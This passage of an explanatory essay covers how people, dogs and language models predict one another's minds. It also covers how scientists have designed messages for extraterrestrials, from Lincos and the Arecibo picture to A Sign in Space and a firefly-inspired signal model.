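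Arizona State University's *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) attributes such errors partly to a habit of projecting human emotions onto pets. That fits the results, but the participants' method was reasonable. A situation is usually good evidence of how an animal feels if we know what the animal likes, and most dogs do prefer toys to vacuum cleaners. The researchers had no separate measure of what the dog felt, so they relied on the situation too, and a "correct" rating was one that matched the real situation. Zsófia Virányi, a dog researcher outside the team, told Science News that the results concern only this one dog, and that floppy-eared dogs like him are harder to read.

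We would not know what an alien likes or what its movements mean, and the second experiment suggests that we might not notice that we don't know. Participants relied on a guess about the situation but thought they had seen the answer in the dog.

### People predicting language models

Someone who can answer a university physics question can nearly always do school arithmetic. People use rules like this to judge one another's abilities. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines what happens when people apply them to a language model. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

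For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an answer to one did not change anyone's expectations about the other. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, had little effect on what people expected in arithmetic. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones did.

To find out whether the estimates were any good, Vafa and colleagues scored them against the real answers of eight models. If b is a person's confidence that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong,

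score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The number α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. The two count equally at α = 1. At α = 99, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much, which suits someone who would use the model only if at least 99 per cent sure it would answer correctly. With scores rescaled so that the best possible was 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at α = 1, with 0.569, but lowest at α = 99, with 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392 at α = 99.

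Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. The scores support this only weakly, because 0.379 and 0.392 are very close and the confidence figures are estimates from a program trained on the survey. Their individual examples are more persuasive. One large model worked out an economic quantity and then got a simple sum wrong. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions, but failed on another puzzle with almost the same wording. Ashesh Rambachan explains in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* that language models don't have people's patterns of expertise.

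Those models are now obsolete, and many of their mistakes no longer occur, but the general problem may remain. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers about "potemkin understanding", in which a model can, for example, define a metaphor but can't reliably pick out the metaphors in a text, a combination that would seem very odd in a person.

Asking a model about its beliefs is a better way to predict it than treating it as a clever student. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports asking language models for probabilities in some questions and for decisions in others. A statistical model then used the probabilities to predict the decisions, much as we might ask a man how likely rain is and then guess whether he will take an umbrella. It accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the decisions of highly capable models, and much less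 for weaker ones. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, except that the researchers measured the beliefs instead of working out which beliefs the target ought to have. The result is encouraging for predicting a very capable alien, but the alien would first have to answer a long list of questions.

Motives seem to be harder to predict. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's predictions of how motivating a model would find various tasks with the model's own reports, and found a correlation of 0.39. Predictions of how motivating *humans* would find the same tasks correlated slightly better with the model's reports, at 0.47. The difference is too small to mean much, but trying to allow for the model being a machine evidently didn't make people's predictions more accurate. The reports also may not reveal any real motives, since a model that learned from human writing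 will tend to describe tasks as humans do.

### Language models predicting people

Language models have had far more evidence about us than we have about any alien. Yet *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested systematically overestimated how rational we are.

Suppose we offer someone either $40 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $100. The gamble has the higher expected value:

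0.5 × $100 = $50

Someone who always maximised expected value would turn down the $40, but many people prefer it. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 choices like this, each of which at least 15 people had faced in an earlier study. They asked several models to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose.

People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the choices that would maximise expected value. GPT-4o's predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the value-maximising choices, but at only 0.61 with what people actually chose. Leaving out step-by-step reasoning made the predictions less rational but no more accurate. Without that reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's predictions in some cases seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the humans had chosen.

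The models did much better at matching what people think of one another. In a second task, they inferred a person's preferences from that person's choices. GPT-4o's inferences had a 0.97 correlation with people's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may partly explain the models' assumption, since writers and editors remove many mistakes before publication. An alien that knew us only from our books might also overestimate how rational we are.

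These were models from 2024, and the evidence on newer ones is indirect. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering still maximise expected gains by default when they choose for themselves. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, but that advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Neither result shows whether a newer model would still expect *people* to be so rational, because a model could maximise expected value in its own choices and still predict that people won't.

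Newer models can do at least as well as people in games that reward anticipating an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and 2,099 copies of various models each play one of two games. In one, an employee repeatedly decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. The other was a version of rock-paper-scissors. GPT-5 did about as well as people in the first game and better than people in the second. However, the opponents were computer algorithms, so the games didn't test how well people or models could predict a human.

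The games also show that a player can score higher without understanding the opponent better. Sohail and colleagues told some models to predict the employer's next move before choosing their own. Gemini's average score rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, although its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss.

A more promising remedy is to train a model on people's actual responses. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 18,480 of the answers to their survey. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's expectations and one that hadn't, BERT correctly told them apart 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4, given only ten examples, did so 64 per cent of the time.

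In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues took this approach much further with a model called Centaur. They trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They claimed that Centaur could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) rejects that claim. It argues that a model that simulated people should still agree with them when a question is reworded. When the researchers reworded a set of moral scenarios, the models' answers no longer consistently matched people's, though Centaur and Llama came closer than two older models from OpenAI. Rewording is a sensible test because a model's training text may have included a well-known scenario, perhaps along with people's answers to it. The result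 refutes the word "any", but it doesn't show that Centaur is bad at predicting gambles or memory tests like those it learned from. For an alien, we would have no such data to train on.

### Teaching arithmetic by radio

Unlike people and language models, the designers of interstellar messages and their recipients have no language in common. In a 1965 talk, *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the professional codebreaker Lambros Callimahos called the task of designing such messages "inverse cryptography", because they should be as easy as possible for a stranger to understand, whereas an ordinary code hides its meaning.

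In 1952 the British mathematician Lancelot Hogben proposed starting messages to aliens with numbers, as the most universal idea. The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal built a whole language on this plan in his book *Lincos* (1960), which teaches arithmetic first. Each number is initially sent as that many short pulses. Freudenthal sends five pulses, a new signal, and three pulses, then seven, the same signal, and two. After many such examples, the receiver should guess that the signal means "is greater than". He introduces signals for "less than", "equals", "plus" and "minus" in the same way. Then he equates groups of pulses with binary numerals, which shorten the messages, and introduces letters that can stand for any number.

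At each step, the receiver has to guess a rule from examples, as in Goodman's emerald puzzle. The signal between five pulses and three could mean "is greater than", "is different from", or "is greater than, until the year 2100". More examples rule out the second reading, because the smaller number never comes first, but the receiver can rule out the third only if it has an inductive bias like ours.

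After arithmetic and some logic, Freudenthal teaches units of time, and then behaviour. Two characters set each other problems, and one judges the other's answers "good" or "bad". When asked for x if 4x = 10, the character who answers 10/4 is told this is bad, while 5/2 is good. The receiver should gather that "good" is different from "true", since 10/4 is also true. But to understand the judgment, the receiver needs to know that human teachers prefer fractions in their lowest terms, which an alien seems unlikely to know.

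Callimahos reported a general view, among those who had taken the trouble to study *Lincos*, that it was too difficult. He wrote a shorter message of his own, using 32 different signals that he printed as letters and other symbols. It begins by showing that A is 1, B is 2, and so on up to J, which is 10. Then come lines such as these:

A K A L B

B K C L E

The first is 1 + 1 = 2 and the second is 2 + 3 = 5, so K is "plus" and L is "equals". By the twenty-first line the message has reached e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, a famous equation that links five basic numbers. The message then introduces words. One new code follows 2 + 3 = 5 and another follows 2 + 4 = 5, so the reader learns that they mean "true" and "false". By the end, a reader knows enough to ask the senders a question, and Callimahos invited his own readers to ask about Goldbach's conjecture.

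He also expected aliens to get our attention with prime numbers, though on Narens's account a technological species might have no concept of a prime. The opening sums are safer because they fit within the algebra Narens describes.

### Messages that are pictures

Instead of teaching a language, a sender can transmit a picture as a string of ones and zeros. The receiver has to find out how long the rows are. Take these 15 digits:

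111101101101111

The digits 111101101101111 form a hollow rectangle when arranged in five rows of three (111, 101, 101, 101, 111), but no recognizable shape in three rows of five (11110, 11011, 01111). Senders usually make the number of digits the product of two primes, so that recipients have only two grids to try.

The astronomer Frank Drake made a message like this after a meeting on extraterrestrial intelligence at Green Bank, West Virginia, in 1961. It had 551 digits, or 19 × 29, and showed a two-legged creature, its sun and planets, and diagrams of carbon and oxygen atoms. He mailed the digits to the other scientists who had attended. By his own account, only the engineer Bernard Oliver worked it out. The recipients were among the people best prepared to solve the puzzle, and had recently discussed the subject with Drake.

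Oliver then composed a message with 1,271 digits, or 31 × 41, as if from another planet. Callimahos explains the picture it forms. A column of dots down the left side stands for eight planets, with a binary number beside each. A male and a female each stand on two legs, and the male points at the fourth planet, where they live. A wavy line from the third planet means that it is covered with water, and a fish means that the creatures have visited it. A bracket beside the female contains the number 11, which makes the creatures 2.31 metres tall if the unit is the 21-centimetre wavelength of the transmission.

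Finding the grid takes little more than patience, but almost every later step depends on human drawing conventions. We read an outstretched arm as pointing, a wavy line as water and a bracket as a measurement because we have seen thousands of diagrams that use them. Callimahos assumed that all higher forms of life would have sight or something equivalent. Even if he was right, a species could see well and not share these conventions.

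In 1974 Drake and others sent a picture into space from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. Its 1,679 digits, the product of the primes 23 and 73, show the numbers from one to ten, some of the chemistry of DNA, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope. Brooks, Janin and colleagues (2025), in *A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien*, note that the primes were meant to help recipients decode the message. Recipients who had never thought about primes could still try one row length after another until the columns lined up. The target was a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away, so nobody on Earth will find out whether anyone there decoded the message for at least 50,000 years.

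### A message from Mars orbit

A more recent trial, *A Sign in Space*, used a real radio signal. The artist Daniela de Paulis and a small team composed a message in secret, and a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted it on 24 May 2023. Radio telescopes in California, West Virginia and Italy picked it up. The project put the recordings online and invited anyone to try to decode them, and thousands of people took part.

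Participants first had to separate the message from the spacecraft's ordinary radio data, which took about ten days. They found a picture, mostly black with scattered white dots. Many people thought it looked like a star map and spent months trying to match it to something.

In June 2024 an American father and daughter, Ken and Keli Chaffin, found the solution. They treated the dots as one moment in a cellular automaton and ran it forward. The dots moved according to simple rules and gathered into five clusters, which the Chaffins recognised as diagrams of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. De Paulis confirmed that this was the intended image.

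She left its meaning open, and participants have kept arguing about it. Five amino acids could be a description of what the senders are made of, a question about what we are made of, or instructions for making something. The participants agreed on every dot in the picture, but nothing in it favors one of these readings over the others.

Every receiver in these trials was human. Drake's colleagues, Callimahos's readers and the Chaffins had all learned to count as the senders had, and they had seen the same sort of diagrams at school. The participants in *A Sign in Space* also knew that an artist had made the message and that it had a solution, which gave them reason to keep working on it for a year. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, which may have depended on conventions that an alien wouldn't have. If people who share the sender's culture can't read a picture,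 reading it must take more than general intelligence.

### Flashing like a firefly

Searchers may be able to recognise a signal without decoding it. Brooks and colleagues take fireflies as their model. When several species flash in the same field at night, each needs a pattern that its own females won't confuse with the others. It also needs to keep its flashes short, because flashing attracts predators and uses energy. A biologist can pick out the pattern of one species without knowing that it is an invitation to mate.

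In the astronomical version, pulsars take the place of the other species. Pulsars are collapsed stars that send out regular pulses of radio waves as they spin. Brooks and colleagues took 158 pulsars within about 16,000 light-years of Earth, treated each as a light that switches on and off, and looked for the artificial signal that would stand out most.

To compare two signals, they line them up in every possible way and find the longest stretch during which both are on or both are off. They divide that by the longer of the two periods. If one signal repeats every 100 seconds, the other every 60, and the longest match lasts 30 seconds, their similarity is 0.30. A candidate's cost combines s, its average similarity to all the pulsars, with e, the share of the time it is on:

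cost = 100 × (ws + (1 − w)e)

Here w is how much being distinctive matters relative to saving energy. With w = 0.5, a signal with an average similarity of 0.30 that is on for a tenth of the time has a penalty of 20.

When energy was ignored, the best signal repeated at intervals of just under 25 milliseconds and was on for 36 per cent of the time. A single different signal was best at all the other settings tested, and it was on for only about 0.4 per cent of the time. When energy was ignored, the artificial signal was more distinctive than all but two of the real pulsars. Those two spin unusually fast, which old pulsars can do after pulling in matter from a companion star, so they are probably natural.

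Cocconi and Morrison expected the senders to choose a frequency that everyone would think of. These senders instead choose a pattern that nothing around them produces, which has the advantage that the receiver doesn't need to share their mathematics or their way of drawing. But the best-scoring signals lay at the edges of the range the researchers allowed, which they based on typical pulsars, so the result depends partly on those limits. When they searched faster signals, they found one that beat both exceptions. Distinctive signals can also have natural causes. Astronomers briefly wondered whether the first pulsar, discovered in 1967, was artificial, because nothing else they knew of flashed so regularly.

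Brooks and colleagues call their work a toy model and a thought experiment, and it assumes a good deal about the senders. They must want to be noticed. To shine as brightly as a pulsar, they would need roughly 25 billion times the power that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev attributed in 1964 to a civilisation like ours. To stand out, they must also work out what our sky looks like, including which pulsars are visible from Earth, since a pulsar's beam sweeps across some planets and misses others.
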